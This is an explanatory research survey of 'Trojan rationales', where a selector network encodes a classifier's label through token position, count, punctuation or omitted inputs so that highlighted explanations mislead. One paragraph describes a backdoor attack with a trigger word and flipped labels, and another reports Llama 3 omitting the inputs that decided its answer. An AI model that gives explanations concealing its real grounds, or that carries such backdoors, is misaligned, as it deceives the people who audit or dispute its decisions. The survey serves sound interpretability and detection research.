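# Trojan rationales: how a selector can pass the predicted label to its predictor through its choice of tokens

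## How selector and predictor models work and what their highlights promise

A Trojan rationale is a set of words that is highlighted in a text to explain how a program classified it but reveals the program's answer through something other than the words' meaning. The term comes from research on text classifiers, which are programs that assign a label to a document, such as positive or negative for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and inspecting the millions of numbers inside one does not show why it labelled a particular review negative. Some methods estimate afterwards how much each word mattered, but these estimates can be wrong.

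Rationale extraction builds the explanation into the classifier by splitting it into two networks. The selector processes the whole document and picks a few tokens (words and punctuation marks). The predictor receives only those tokens and outputs the label. These tokens are the rationale, which people see highlighted in the text as the explanation. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola introduced the design in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (2016), with fields like medicine in mind, where someone must be able to check the grounds for a decision. They called the selector a generator and the predictor an encoder, and many later papers still say "generator". The design has changed little since then, and Dai and Goebel use it with current language and image networks in *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026).

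### One review, step by step

Lei and colleagues worked with beer reviews from a website where drinkers rate look, smell and taste separately. In their opening example a reviewer gives five stars for look, and the rationale is the phrase "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". A shorter, invented review makes the steps easier to follow. Suppose the task is to tell whether the writer liked the beer's appearance:

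| Token | pours | cloudy | and | brown | , | smells | wonderful | . |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predictor receives | – | cloudy | and | brown | – | – | – | – |

The selector uses the whole review to compute a probability of picking each token. It then samples a one or a zero for each token from these probabilities, and the resulting string is the mask. The network represents each token as a list of numbers and multiplies it by its mask value. Multiplying by one leaves the token unchanged, and multiplying by zero sets all its numbers to zero. If x is the input, z the mask and y the label, the rationale is z ⊙ x, the input multiplied token by token by the mask, and the predictor has to predict y from z ⊙ x. Here it receives "cloudy and brown" and should output "negative".

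In Dai and Goebel's models, the masked tokens stay in the sequence as zeros, and the network adds position information after the masking. The predictor therefore still receives the positions of the surviving words (second, third and fourth), even though it doesn't receive the word "wonderful".

The training data consist of texts with their labels. Nobody marks which words the selector ought to pick. Lei and colleagues trained both networks together, so that each adapts to the other (joint training), to minimise a single cost:

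cost(z, x, y) = ‖pred(z ⊙ x) − y‖² + λ₁‖z‖ + λ₂ Σₜ |zₜ − zₜ₋₁|

The first term is the squared error of the predictor's output, pred(z ⊙ x). It suits star ratings, which the researchers rescaled to between 0 and 1; for yes-or-no labels, later models usually penalise a low probability on the correct class. The term ‖z‖ counts the selected tokens. The final sum counts the places where the mask switches between 0 and 1, so a phrase gets a smaller penalty than the same number of scattered words. The researcher sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂. In the beer review, "cloudy and brown" has three tokens and two switches, for a penalty of 3λ₁ + 2λ₂. Dropping "and" removes one token but adds two switches, so the penalty becomes 2λ₁ + 4λ₂. The unbroken phrase has the smaller penalty whenever λ₁ is less than twice λ₂. Since the selector draws its masks at random, training minimises the average loss over the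 masks it might draw, summed over all the training texts.

Later work has mostly adjusted the length penalty. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (Jain, Pinter and colleagues, 2020) applies no penalty until the rationale exceeds a set length. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) penalizes any departure, up or down, from a target share of the text. Dai and Goebel penalize the square of that departure, and for film reviews they mostly set the target at a tenth of the tokens. In all these versions, the penalties control how many tokens the selector picks, and in most they also control how closely the tokens cluster. The error term controls whether the predictor gets the label right, and no term refers to what the tokens mean.

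Training adjusts a network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, but a yes-or-no choice gives no such direction because a tiny adjustment usually leaves the choice unchanged. Lei and colleagues got around this by sampling a few masks, computing the loss for each, and shifting the selector's probabilities towards the masks with lower loss. Dai and Goebel use the hard choice to compute the prediction and a smooth approximation of it to compute the gradient.

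The early results were encouraging. About a thousand of the beer reviews had notes marking which aspect each sentence discussed. For appearance, 96% of the words that the best selector picked were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a network that weights words by attention and 38% for an older linear classifier. But the test is lenient, because any word from the right sentence counts as correct, even an uninformative one like "the".

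### Sufficiency and comprehensiveness

What should a good rationale satisfy? Yu, Chang and colleagues (2019), in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, wrote the requirements down as conditions on probabilities. The core one is sufficiency:

p(y | z ⊙ x) = p(y | x)

In words, the rationale predicts the label exactly as well as the full text does. If the whole beer review makes "negative" 95% likely, then "cloudy and brown" alone should make it 95% likely too. Their condition of comprehensiveness concerns the tokens left behind, (1 − z) ⊙ x:

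H(y | (1 − z) ⊙ x) ≥ H(y | z ⊙ x) + h

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the label remains given what is to the right of the bar, and h is a margin fixed in advance. The label must be more uncertain given the leftover text than given the rationale, by at least h. "Pours , smells wonderful ." passes easily because it contains almost nothing about how the beer looks. Yu and colleagues add a compactness condition, which caps the number of tokens and the number of switches in the mask. Without such a cap, the whole text would count as a perfectly sufficient rationale.

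Lei and colleagues' training objective rewards sufficiency and compactness but not comprehensiveness, because no term in it evaluates the tokens left out. This was Yu and colleagues' main criticism of the two-part design.

These conditions refer to the true probabilities of the labels, which nobody has, so in practice researchers compute scores from a trained model. The usual ones come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benmark of seven datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages. Let m(x) be the probability that a model gives, from the full text, to the class it predicts. Let m(r) be its probability for the same class from the rationale alone, and m(x∖r) its probability from the text with the rationale cut out. Then:

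sufficiency = m(x) − m(r)

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x∖r)

Suppose the model gives "negative" a probability of 0.90 on the full beer review, 0.85 on the highlight "cloudy and brown" alone, and 0.40 on the rest of the review. The highlight's sufficiency score is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05, and its comprehensiveness score is 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. A good rationale has a low sufficiency score and a high comprehensiveness score. Both scores depend on the model, so the same highlight can be sufficient for one model but not for another.

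DeYoung and colleagues did not apply either score to selector and predictor models, which they regarded as "inherently faithful". They measured only how well the rationales agreed with the human markings, and agreement could be very poor. On film reviews, a model of Lei and colleagues' type, trained on labels alone, scored 0.92 out of 1 for predicting the label but 0.012 for matching the marked passages, or 0.32 when the match was counted word by word. A model can therefore predict very well from words that people would not have chosen. The low match scores do not show that anything was wrong with the rationales, because the annotators had marked whole stretches of text, and a model that picked out isolated but telling adjectives would also have scored badly.

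### Why researchers called the highlights faithful

An explanation is usually called faithful if it reflects the information that the model used. Heat maps of attention weights do not reliably meet this standard. Jain and colleagues point out that a modern language network's representation of each word may already contain information from every other word, so a high weight on "brown" does not mean that the model used the word "brown" itself.

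Selector and predictor models appear to avoid the difficulty by design. The mask turns unselected tokens into zeros before the predictor receives them, and the predictor has no other access to the text, so an unselected word cannot reach it, however large or opaque the predictor is. Jain and colleagues call a model built on this principle "faithful by construction". They train the two parts separately, but their argument for faithfulness relies on the same restriction. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a "certification of exclusion", a guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Liu and colleagues repeated that guarantee in 2025. Dai and Goebel made a stronger claim in 2026, that the design guarantees that the selected features are the ones the prediction uses.

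The architecture supports a weaker claim than that. It limits what the predictor receives, but the selector still reads every word, and a word it leaves out can affect which others it picks. If "foul" replaces "wonderful" in the beer review, the predictor cannot detect the change directly, but the selector can, and if it then picks different tokens, the label may change too. The architecture also doesn't determine how the predictor uses the tokens it receives. The predictor might respond to their meaning or, as Dai and Goebel's handling of positions allows, to where they appear.

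How much this matters depends on what people do with a highlight. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, describe three uses:

- **Dispute.** Somebody contests a decision, for instance in a legal case. They can point to a word outside the highlight and object that the model wrongly ignored it, or point to the highlighted words and object that these ought to have led to a different outcome.
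- **Debug.** A developer wants to know whether an error arose because the model picked the wrong part of the text or because it drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. The repair differs in the two cases.
- **Advice.** A user who does not know the right answer can learn from the highlight which part of the text is relevant, or can use it to judge the model, and trust it less if the highlight consists of commas and stop words.

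Each use assumes that the label follows from what the highlighted words say.

### The problem and its names

The selector has access to the whole text, so it can compute the label itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of tokens, for example through their position or number. If it does, a person who takes the highlighted words as the reason for the label is mistaken, because the predictor is responding to how the tokens were selected rather than to the words themselves.

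Several groups of researchers have found this problem and given it names with slightly different meanings. Jacovi and Goldberg define a *Trojan explanation* as one that carries information in a way its reader would not expect. A Trojan rationale is a Trojan explanation made up of selected tokens. The definition has no precise boundary because it depends on what the reader expects, and Jacovi and Goldberg accept that there are limitless ways to carry information unexpectedly.

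*Degeneration* is the older term and the usual one in papers on rationale extraction. Yu and colleagues used it in 2019 for rationales that convey the label through trivial information such as punctuation and position. Liu and colleagues describe it as a joint failure of the two networks, in which the predictor is powerful enough to learn any pattern that separates the rationales of opposite classes, and the selector comes to supply such patterns. They define a trivial pattern more exactly, as one that is independent of the label in the original data.

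*Encoding* is the statistical version. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, used the word for a selector that classifies the input and transmits the class through the pattern of its selections. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, later defined it formally in terms of conditional dependence. Under their definition, knowing which tokens were selected gives information about the label beyond what the tokens themselves give. The definition doesn't depend on what a reader expects, so a rationale can be a Trojan without encoding. Suppose that negative reviews really do contain more commas. A predictor that counts the commas in the rationale would surprise its reader, which makes the rationale a Trojan, but the commas themselves carry the information and the selection need not add any.

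Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, use *label leakage* for a different fault from Trojan rationales. Many explanation methods score words for or against one class, so a highlight built from the top scores tends to leave out the evidence against that class. Their example is a hospital note containing the phrase "denies chest pain". If the highlight leaves out "denies", the remaining words mislead through their ordinary meaning rather than through a code, and a patient with a 55% chance of readmission may appear to have an 80% chance.

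In computer security, "Trojan" suggests an attacker, but a Trojan rationale in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense can arise from ordinary training on clean texts. Selector and predictor models can also suffer from the security kind of Trojan. *Backdooring Rationalization* (Kong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies attackers who insert a trigger, such as the stray word "return", into some of the training texts and change the labels of those texts, so that the trained model gives the attacker's chosen label whenever the trigger appears. Standard attacks of this sort often failed because the selector tended to filter out the trigger, so the researchers had to train the selector to include it.

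## The features of a selection that can carry a label

The review "pours cloudy and brown , smells wonderful ." is negative about the beer's appearance. A second invented review, "pours golden and clear , smells awful .", is positive about it. Both have eight tokens, with a comma in fifth place and a full stop at the end. Suppose the selector has already computed each review's label and only has to pass it to the predictor through its choice of tokens.

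Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish three types of ways a selector can pass the label to its predictor. The mask alone can carry the label, so that the words are irrelevant. The chosen tokens can carry it through a mapping that looks arbitrary to a person. Or the selector can leave out evidence for every other label, so that the predictor falls back on the remaining one, which they call the default class.

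### Signals in the mask

The simplest signal is position. In a toy example from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization*, the selector picks the first word of the text for one class and the last word for the other. In the beer reviews, it picks "pours" from the negative one and "awful" from the positive one. The predictor only has to check whether the selected word is first or seventh, but a person sees "awful" highlighted as the reason for a positive prediction. The code would work equally well on gibberish, because the mask 10000000 means "negative" and 00000010 means "positive" whatever the words are.

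The number of selected tokens can also carry the label. Jacovi and Goldberg mention a selector that highlights more tokens than it leaves out for one of the classes. It might select five of the eight tokens in the negative review, "pours cloudy and brown ,", and only three in the positive one, "golden and clear". The predictor then counts the tokens without using their meaning. The highlighted words look sensible, so a reader would have no reason to suspect the selection.

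A mask can also reveal the label when the selector picks exactly what a person would pick. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) describes a task where the label is whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A reasonable method marks the object's pixels, and the location of the marks reveals the answer even if the pixel values are hidden.

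*Extractive Adversarial Networks* (Carton, Mei and Resnick, 2018) describes a similar leak in the unselected words. Its system highlights personal attacks in online comments, and an extra network tries to predict the label from the words that were not selected. The selector removes the attacks from abusive comments and little or nothing from harmless ones, so the extra network could recognise an abusive comment from the gaps alone.

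### Signals in the type of token

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization*, Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) describe a punctuation code in which the selector picks a single comma for one class and a single full stop for the other. Both beer reviews contain both marks, so the selector can send either label from either review. The predictor treats the comma as negative and the full stop as positive, or the reverse, because the assignment is arbitrary. The less obvious codes that Jacovi and Goldberg list include the number of capital letters in the highlight and the distance between dashes.

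Unlike position codes, token codes are limited by the words in the text because, as Chang and colleagues point out, a selector can pick a word only if the text contains it. If a comma signals a negative label and a short review has no comma, the selector needs a substitute that the predictor also treats as negative. Punctuation marks and words like "the" make good signals because almost every text has them.

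In real output it can be hard to tell a code from a clumsy choice of evidence. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* includes a negative review of a beer that is "really cloudy" and "pretty gross", with "no head, no lacing" (no foam on top and none left on the glass). One trained model, whose selector also received a predicted label as input, picked ". looks", "no" and "no". The paper presents this as a degenerate rationale, and the full stop is hard to defend as evidence, but the two uses of "no" fairly reflect a beer with neither head nor lacing. The highlight alone doesn't show whether the predictor responded to the meaning of "no" or had learned to treat it as a flag.

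### Signalling by absence

The selector can also treat one class as the default. It might pick "cloudy and brown" from the negative review and nothing from the positive one, and the predictor would then output "positive" whenever it receives an empty rationale. If a length rule forces the selector to pick something, it can pick filler such as "and". This also works with more than two classes. One dataset that Jain and colleagues used sorts news stories into science, sports, business and world news. A selector could pick informative words for the first three topics and filler for world news, and the predictor could still label all four correctly.

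Carton and colleagues deliberately make "harmless" the default prediction for an empty rationale. A harmless comment usually contains no phrase that proves it harmless, so an empty rationale is a natural result. In their model, the score for an empty rationale depends only on the bias of the predictor's final layer. With the usual random starting value, that score is roughly 0.5, halfway between harmless and abusive. They set the bias to −2.94, which lowers the score to 0.05, and this improved the model's performance.

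Whether such a highlight is a Trojan depends on the reader. A moderator who has learned that an unmarked comment means "no attack found" interprets it correctly. It is a Trojan for someone who expects positive evidence for every label and searches the filler words for a reason.

### How much a mask can carry

The number of masks that a selector may choose from sets a ceiling on what the mask alone can convey. A choice among N masks carries at most log₂ N bits, and a yes-or-no label needs one bit. For a text of 100 tokens, the ceilings are:

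| What the selector may pick | Possible masks | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Any ten tokens | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 44 |
| Ten tokens in exactly two separate runs | 36,855 | 15.2 |
| Any one token | 100 | 6.6 |
| Ten tokens in one unbroken run | 91 | 6.5 |

The top figure is the number of ways to choose 10 tokens from 100, or 100! / (10! × 90!). The bottom one is small because an unbroken run of ten can start in only 91 places. Banning gaps therefore removes most of the capacity, but the remaining selections can still distinguish 91 classes, and beer reviews have only two. Longer texts increase the capacity. The film reviews that Jain and colleagues used average 728 tokens. Choosing any 73 of these, about a tenth, allows about 338 bits, and choosing a single run of 73 still allows 9.4.

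Limits on length and gaps therefore don't stop the selector from passing the label to the predictor, and a penalty on length can even favour a selection that encodes the label. Under the cost function of Lei and colleagues, the phrase "cloudy and brown" is penalised 3λ₁ + 2λ₂, and a lone comma only λ₁ + 2λ₂. If the predictor gets the label right in both cases, the comma has the lower total cost.

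Jethani and colleagues show that when the input fully determines the label, a single selected feature can identify the class, provided there are no more classes than features. A selection can also convey an uncertain label, because the predictor can map each mask to a set of probabilities. In a 100-token review, for instance, selecting token 73 could stand for a 73% chance that the review is positive.

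These figures are upper limits on how much information a selector could pass through its mask. A selector that picks genuine evidence also produces a different mask for nearly every text, so a large capacity doesn't indicate that a model uses a code. Only a rule that allows a single mask, such as always taking the first ten tokens, would reduce the capacity to zero, but it would also leave the selector no choice of tokens.

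### What blanking and deleting leave for the predictor

A mask can carry a label only if the predictor can detect the relevant part of the mask, which depends on how the model treats the unselected tokens. Many models replace these tokens in place with zeros or with a mask token, which Jethani and colleagues describe as a value no real input can equal. The predictor can then reconstruct the entire mask from the positions of the replaced tokens.

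Rong and colleagues call this kind of replacement invertible and work out its consequences. Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the masked input. I stands for mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Then:

I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′)

The left side is what the masked input reveals about the class. On the right, I(C; x′ | M) is what the visible values add once the mask is known, and I(C; M) is what the mask reveals by itself. The subtracted term is what the mask would add once x′ is known. With blanking, that term is zero because x′ shows the whole mask, so all the mask's information about the class reaches the predictor. In the code that uses the first or last word, with both classes equally common, the mask supplies one bit and the visible words add nothing. Rong and colleagues derived the formula to analyse tests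 on images, but it also applies to masks over text.

The alternative is to delete the unselected tokens and close the gaps. Lei and colleagues describe the selector in these terms, as a mapping from the text to a shorter sequence of words, and the predictor of Jain and colleagues receives only the extracted snippet. After deletion, "pours" and "awful" are both one-word texts, and the predictor has no way to tell that one came first and the other seventh. The table shows which signals survive:

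| Signal | Blanked in place | Deleted, any number of tokens | Deleted, number set in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and gaps | survives | hidden | hidden |
| Number of tokens | survives | survives | unavailable |
| Type of token | survives | survives | survives |
| Order of tokens | survives | survives | survives |

Jain and colleagues fix the number of selected tokens in advance, taking either the k highest-scoring tokens or the best run of k consecutive tokens. The selector then can't pass the label through the number of tokens, but it can still do so by choosing a comma or a full stop.

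A selector can encode the label in the order of the tokens it picks. It cannot rearrange the text, but it can often choose between several copies of the same punctuation mark. The cloudy beer review in *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* has commas both before and after its first full stop. A selector can pick an early comma and that full stop to send ", ." to the predictor, or the full stop and a later comma to send ". ,". The two rationales contain the same tokens, but a predictor that is sensitive to word order can tell them apart.

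A position code can also become a token code. A selector might pick the first token of a text for one class and the last token for the other. If punctuation marks count as tokens, the last token is usually a full stop, while the first is usually a word. The predictor can then separate the classes by checking for a full stop, even though deleting the other tokens has hidden the selected token's position.

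Deletion has its own drawback, because it removes position, which is sometimes legitimate information. Puli and colleagues therefore keep track of position in their definition of an explanation. A heart rate above 110 can occur in a healthy patient, but a temperature of 110°F is almost always fatal, so the number is of little use without its place in the record. Deletion can also create phrases that the writer never used. If the selector picks "not" and "good" from "not cheap but good", the predictor receives "not good".

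### Apt words chosen for hidden reasons

A selector can also pass the label through an apt word, which looks less odd than a comma or a stray word. It decides the label on grounds that it leaves out of the selection, then picks a word that leads the predictor to the same label. Jacovi and Goldberg call this a dominant selector. In their fictional example, a reviewer finds a film about the history of Iran interesting and is only disappointed that it is so short. The model wrongly labels the review negative, mainly because "Iran" is strongly associated with negative reviews in its training data. Replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" would change the label to positive. But the selector picks "disappointed" because the developers trained it to imitate highlights made by people, who avoid giving a country's name as a reason.

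The word "disappointed" is a weak clue by itself, since reviewers also write "not disappointed". It becomes a strong clue because the selector picks it only after predicting a negative label. Suppose that 100 reviews contain the word and 60 of them are negative. The selector picks it in only 50 of the 100 reviews, where other words already point to a negative label, and 48 of those 50 are negative. The predictor then learns that a review is negative 96% of the time when "disappointed" is selected, compared with 60% of the time when the word is merely present.

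Their other example is a long, mixed review of a book holder, which two fictional models both label positive. One highlights only the word "nice", and the other highlights enough of the review to summarize it. If a user objects that the holder's sturdiness should not have affected the decision, nobody can check from "nice" alone whether it did, because the selector may have relied on any part of the review before picking that word. The design doesn't guarantee that the other model's selector behaved any differently, even though its summary looks safer.

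Jacovi and Goldberg treat dominant selectors as a separate failure, which need not involve a Trojan. For example, the highlighted word "disappointed" conveys a negative opinion, as a reader would expect, but the highlight is misleading because it omits the word that determined the decision.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, 2023) describes a closely related idea, *prediction-based encoding*, in which an explanation is built from the predicted label alone, with no other access to the model. In one method, a classifier first labels the full text. For each word in that text, the method divides the word's frequency in training texts with that label by its frequency in the other texts, then picks the words with the highest ratios. If "terrible" occurs in 9% of negative reviews and 1% of positive ones, its ratio for the negative class is 9,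 while "the" has a ratio of about 1. On a set of film reviews, a single word chosen this way was enough to recover the classifier's label every time, even though the method never checks which words influenced the classifier.

Puli and colleagues show how a selector that passes on the label can pick a word about the wrong thing. Their reviews mention both the writer's day and a film, so one could read, "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great." "Not great" shows that the review of the film is negative. But "terrible" is a stronger sign of a negative opinion in general, so the selector highlights it, although it describes the day. If the film had been good, the selector would have picked a positive word, even with "terrible" still in the text. The predictor can therefore rely on "terrible" far more than a person who sees only that word and cannot tell what it describes.

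Most prediction-based highlights resemble a dominant selector more than a Trojan, because a word like "terrible" supports a negative label through its ordinary meaning. But the method of Hsia and colleagues can also produce Trojans. If an actor's name happens to occur only in positive reviews, it gets a very high ratio, and the highlight becomes an arbitrary mapping from a token to a label.

### Leaving out the input that directs the decision

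A selector can also omit a *control-flow input*, a part of the input that determines which other part matters. The standard example, from Jethani and colleagues, is predicting deaths among patients with chest pain. The level of troponin in the blood indicates heart injury. If it is abnormal, a heart scan is the best guide to the patient's risk. If it is normal, the pain may have another cause, and a chest X-ray may be more useful. The selector can use the troponin result to choose between the two images and pass on only the chosen one. The predictor treats the two kinds of image differently and never needs the blood test. A doctor looking at the highlight would not learn that the blood test played a part.

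Puli and colleagues reduce the problem to three bits. The label equals the first bit if the third is 1, and it equals the second bit if the third is 0. The selector reads the third bit and passes on whichever of the other two decides the label. If the first two bits are 0 and 1, the results are:

| Third bit | Selector passes on | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | first bit, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | second bit, 1 | 1 |

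The predictor is always right if it repeats the bit it receives. Deleting the unselected bits and closing the gaps would not change its output, because it doesn't need to know the bit's original position. Someone who sees only the explanation cannot tell why the first bit mattered in one case and the second in the other.

The same omission appears in highlights written by a language model. Puli and colleagues asked Meta's Llama 3 to judge what short reviews said about a film and to select all the words it had based its answer on. Each review gave one adjective for the writer's day and one for the film, and some ended with an instruction to reverse the adjectives. In more than 70% of cases, the model selected the adjective that applied to the film but left out the control-flow input, the sentence that determined which adjective that was. No separate predictor was involved, so this was not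 a code passed between two networks.

A rationale that omits a control-flow input is only sometimes a Trojan. In the three-bit example, the highlight shows that the selected bit is the relevant one, which is what people normally take a highlight to mean. The explanation is incomplete, but it conveys information in the way readers expect. The chest-pain model would contain a Trojan if its predictor raised the estimated risk merely because it had received a heart scan, whatever the scan showed. The mask would then signal an abnormal troponin result by including the scan, and a doctor who looked for the reason in the image would be looking in the wrong place.

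## Why a coded selection passes the sufficiency test

A rationale is sufficient if it predicts the label as well as the whole text does. This looks like a demand on the chosen words, but a selector can meet it with words that have no bearing on the label. Take the code from *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* in which the selector picks the first word of a negative review and the last word of a positive one. The argument has five steps:

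1. The selector receives the whole text and can be as capable as an ordinary classifier, so it can work out the label. From "pours cloudy and brown , smells wonderful ." it computes "negative".
2. It gives each label its own selection. Here it picks "pours". From "pours golden and clear , smells awful ." it would pick "awful".
3. The predictor learns this assignment during training and can recover the label from the selection. The label is then as certain given the rationale as it is given the full text: p(y | z ⊙ x) = p(y | x).
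4. The rationale is therefore sufficient. At one token, it is also as short as a non-empty rationale can be.
5. Yet neither word bears on the label. Both reviews begin with "pours", and "awful" describes the smell.

The problem is in the third step. The masked text z ⊙ x contains the chosen words but also shows which words the selector chose, and the sufficiency condition counts information from both. Jethani and colleagues set a stricter condition, p(y | xᵥ) = p(y | x), where v is the set of chosen positions and xᵥ is the words in those positions. The left side is the label's probability across all texts with those words in those positions, regardless of what the selector would choose from each text. If half of the reviews that begin with "pours" are negative, the probability of a negative label given that word is 50%, and the coded rationale fails the stricter condition.

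A coded model need not lose any accuracy. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (Zheng, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes how to build one, starting with an ordinary classifier that reads the whole text. A rule then selects the first word if the classifier's output is positive and the first two words if it is negative, and a predictor learns to reproduce the output from that selection. The combined model should be as accurate as the classifier, because the classifier makes every decision. A single selector network can then learn to imitate the classifier and the rule together, and the result looks like any other selector and predictor model.

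### Why a length penalty favours the code

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training can reward extreme brevity of this kind. Let a text have D tokens and K possible labels. Training maximizes the average of

log q(y | z ⊙ x) − λR(z)

where q is the predictor's probability for the correct label and R(z) grows with the number of selected tokens. According to their Lemma 1, if the text fully determines the label and K is no larger than D, the optimum never selects more than one token. In outline, the proof goes like this:

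- Exactly D masks select a single token. Since K ≤ D, each label can have a single-token mask of its own.
- If the selector always uses the mask for the correct label, the predictor can give that label a probability of 1. The log term is then 0, its highest possible value.
- Suppose a rival solution selects two or more tokens in some texts. Replace each of its non-empty selections with the single-token mask for the correct label. The predictions get no worse and the penalty gets smaller, so the rival was not optimal.

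Brevity therefore favours the code whenever genuine evidence takes more than one token, whatever positive value λ has.

Images of handwritten digits easily meet the lemma's size condition, since they have ten classes and 784 pixels. Jethani and colleagues trained L2X, an existing selector and predictor design that sets a fixed limit on selections instead of penalizing them, and allowed it to select one pixel per image. It classified 96.0% of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that received every pixel. The brightness of one pixel can't distinguish ten digits, so nearly all of the information must have come from which pixel the selector picked.

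The lemma restricts the number of selected tokens, but the selected token can still be meaningful. If one meaningful word always determined the label, honest and coded selections would score equally well. The lemma also holds only if the penalty rises with every extra token. Some later models instead penalize any departure from a target length, so a one-token code has no advantage, although a code of the target length can still score as well as an honest selection. Finally, the lemma describes the optimum, which training may never reach.

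Jethani and colleagues extend the idea to uncertain labels, where each mask stands for a set of probabilities. If the predictor might have to output N different sets, the selector needs at most J tokens, where J is the smallest number for which

C(D, 0) + C(D, 1) + … + C(D, J) ≥ N

and C(D, i) is the number of ways to choose i tokens from D. In a 100-token review with two labels, there are 101 masks with at most one token, exactly enough for every whole percentage from 0 to 100. Two tokens are enough for tenths of a percent, and three for hundredths. This result is weaker than Lemma 1, because it establishes that such a code exists and not that training prefers it.

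The same problem arises outside text. *GNN Explanations That Do Not Explain and How to Find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that classify graphs, which are sets of nodes joined by edges, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. In these networks, a selector picks part of the graph and passes it to a predictor. In one example, the label depends on whether a graph has more blue nodes than red ones, and every graph also contains one green and one violet node. The selector can count the red and blue nodes, then pass on the violet node if there are more blue ones and the green node otherwise. Azzolin and colleagues prove that such selections reach the lowest possible expected loss in five published designs, provided that the input determines the label and the selector makes all-or-nothing choices. Swapping green and violet works equally well, so two optimal models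 can give the same explanation for opposite labels.

Their theorem doesn't predict which optimum training will find, and their experiments had mixed results. On sentences from film reviews, a model that could pass on only 10% of the input highlighted punctuation and stop words and reached 82.5% accuracy. A model with a different design highlighted emotional words and reached 83.0%.

### When a selection encodes the label

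Seeing a word is different from knowing that the selector picked it, and Puli and colleagues build their definition of encoding on this difference. Let v be a set of positions and a the values found there. The indicator Eᵥ is 1 if the selector chose exactly the positions in v, and 0 otherwise. The selection encodes if, for some rationales that occur with a probability above zero, the label y still depends on Eᵥ once xᵥ = a is known. This happens when two conditions hold together:

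- **The values do not settle the choice.** p(Eᵥ = 1 | xᵥ = a) is below 1, so other inputs affect whether the selector picks v.
- **The choice adds information.** p(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 1) differs from p(y | xᵥ = a, Eᵥ = 0).

Puli and colleagues illustrate the definition with a model that distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a cold. The selector picks the patient's height if the full record makes pneumonia likely, and hair colour otherwise. A height of 170 cm is no evidence of pneumonia, and it doesn't determine whether the selector will pick height. But its selection shows that pneumonia is likely. This meets both conditions of the definition, so the rationale counts as encoding.

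A selector that always picks the same positions fails the first condition because its choice never varies. One that picks between two words at random fails the second because its choice is unrelated to the label. Neither selector encodes the label, although neither is likely to find good evidence.

If a selection does not encode, then p(y | rationale) = p(y | xᵥ = a), and all the predictive information is in the visible values. Puli and colleagues call this a "what you see is what you get" property. Sufficiency alone does not guarantee this property. A rationale that is sufficient and does not encode meets the stricter goal of Jethani and colleagues, because the visible values alone predict the label as well as the full input does.

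### Three bits and a hidden switch

The height and hair colour example is obvious, but a selection can also encode when every chosen value is real evidence. Puli and colleagues show this with a noisy version of their three-bit example. The bits a, b and c are each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and c again decides whether the label y follows a (if c = 1) or b (if c = 0). This time y copies that bit with probability 0.9 and takes the opposite value otherwise. As before, the selector shows the predictor the bit that y follows and hides c.

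Suppose that a = 1. The probability that y = 1 depends on what else is known:

| Known facts | Probability that y = 1 |
|---|---|
| a = 1 | 0.7 |
| a = 1, and the selector chose a | 0.9 |
| a = 1, and the selector chose b | 0.5 |
| a = 1 and c = 1, with b either 0 or 1 | 0.9 |

The probability of 0.7 is an average over two equally likely cases. When c = 1, y copies a and the probability is 0.9. Otherwise y copies b, which is unrelated to a, and the probability is 0.5. Learning that the selector chose a reveals that c = 1 and raises the probability from 0.7 to 0.9, so the selection encodes. It is also exactly sufficient, because the full input gives the same probability.

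A length penalty favours leaving out c, because passing on both a and c would give the predictor the same 0.9 at twice the length. Jethani and colleagues prove more generally that, with a length penalty, the best joint solution leaves out control-flow inputs, provided that each route to the label uses a different set of inputs.

### Adding comprehensiveness

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* proposes a remedy called comprehensiveness, which limits what the leftover text may reveal about the label. The first-word code fails this condition. After the selector takes "pours" from the negative review, the leftover text still contains "cloudy and brown", so the label is about as certain as before. Any other code that leaves the real evidence behind also fails. The paper's training method enforces the condition with a third network trained to predict the label from the leftover text.

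The three-bit selection passes, however. When c = 1, the selector takes a and leaves b and c. The label y copies a, so b is irrelevant, and c alone doesn't help predict y because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever c is. The same holds with a and b exchanged when c = 0. Puli and colleagues use this independence between the label and the leftover input to prove that two published evaluations based on the leftover input give the selection the best possible score.

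The entropies, in bits, show how little the conditions can distinguish. A fair coin has an entropy of 1:

| What the selector passes on | Number of inputs | Entropy of y given the rationale | Entropy of y given the leftovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| a if c = 1, b if c = 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| a and c if c = 1, b and c if c = 0 | 2 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| Always a | 1 | 0.88 | 0.73 |

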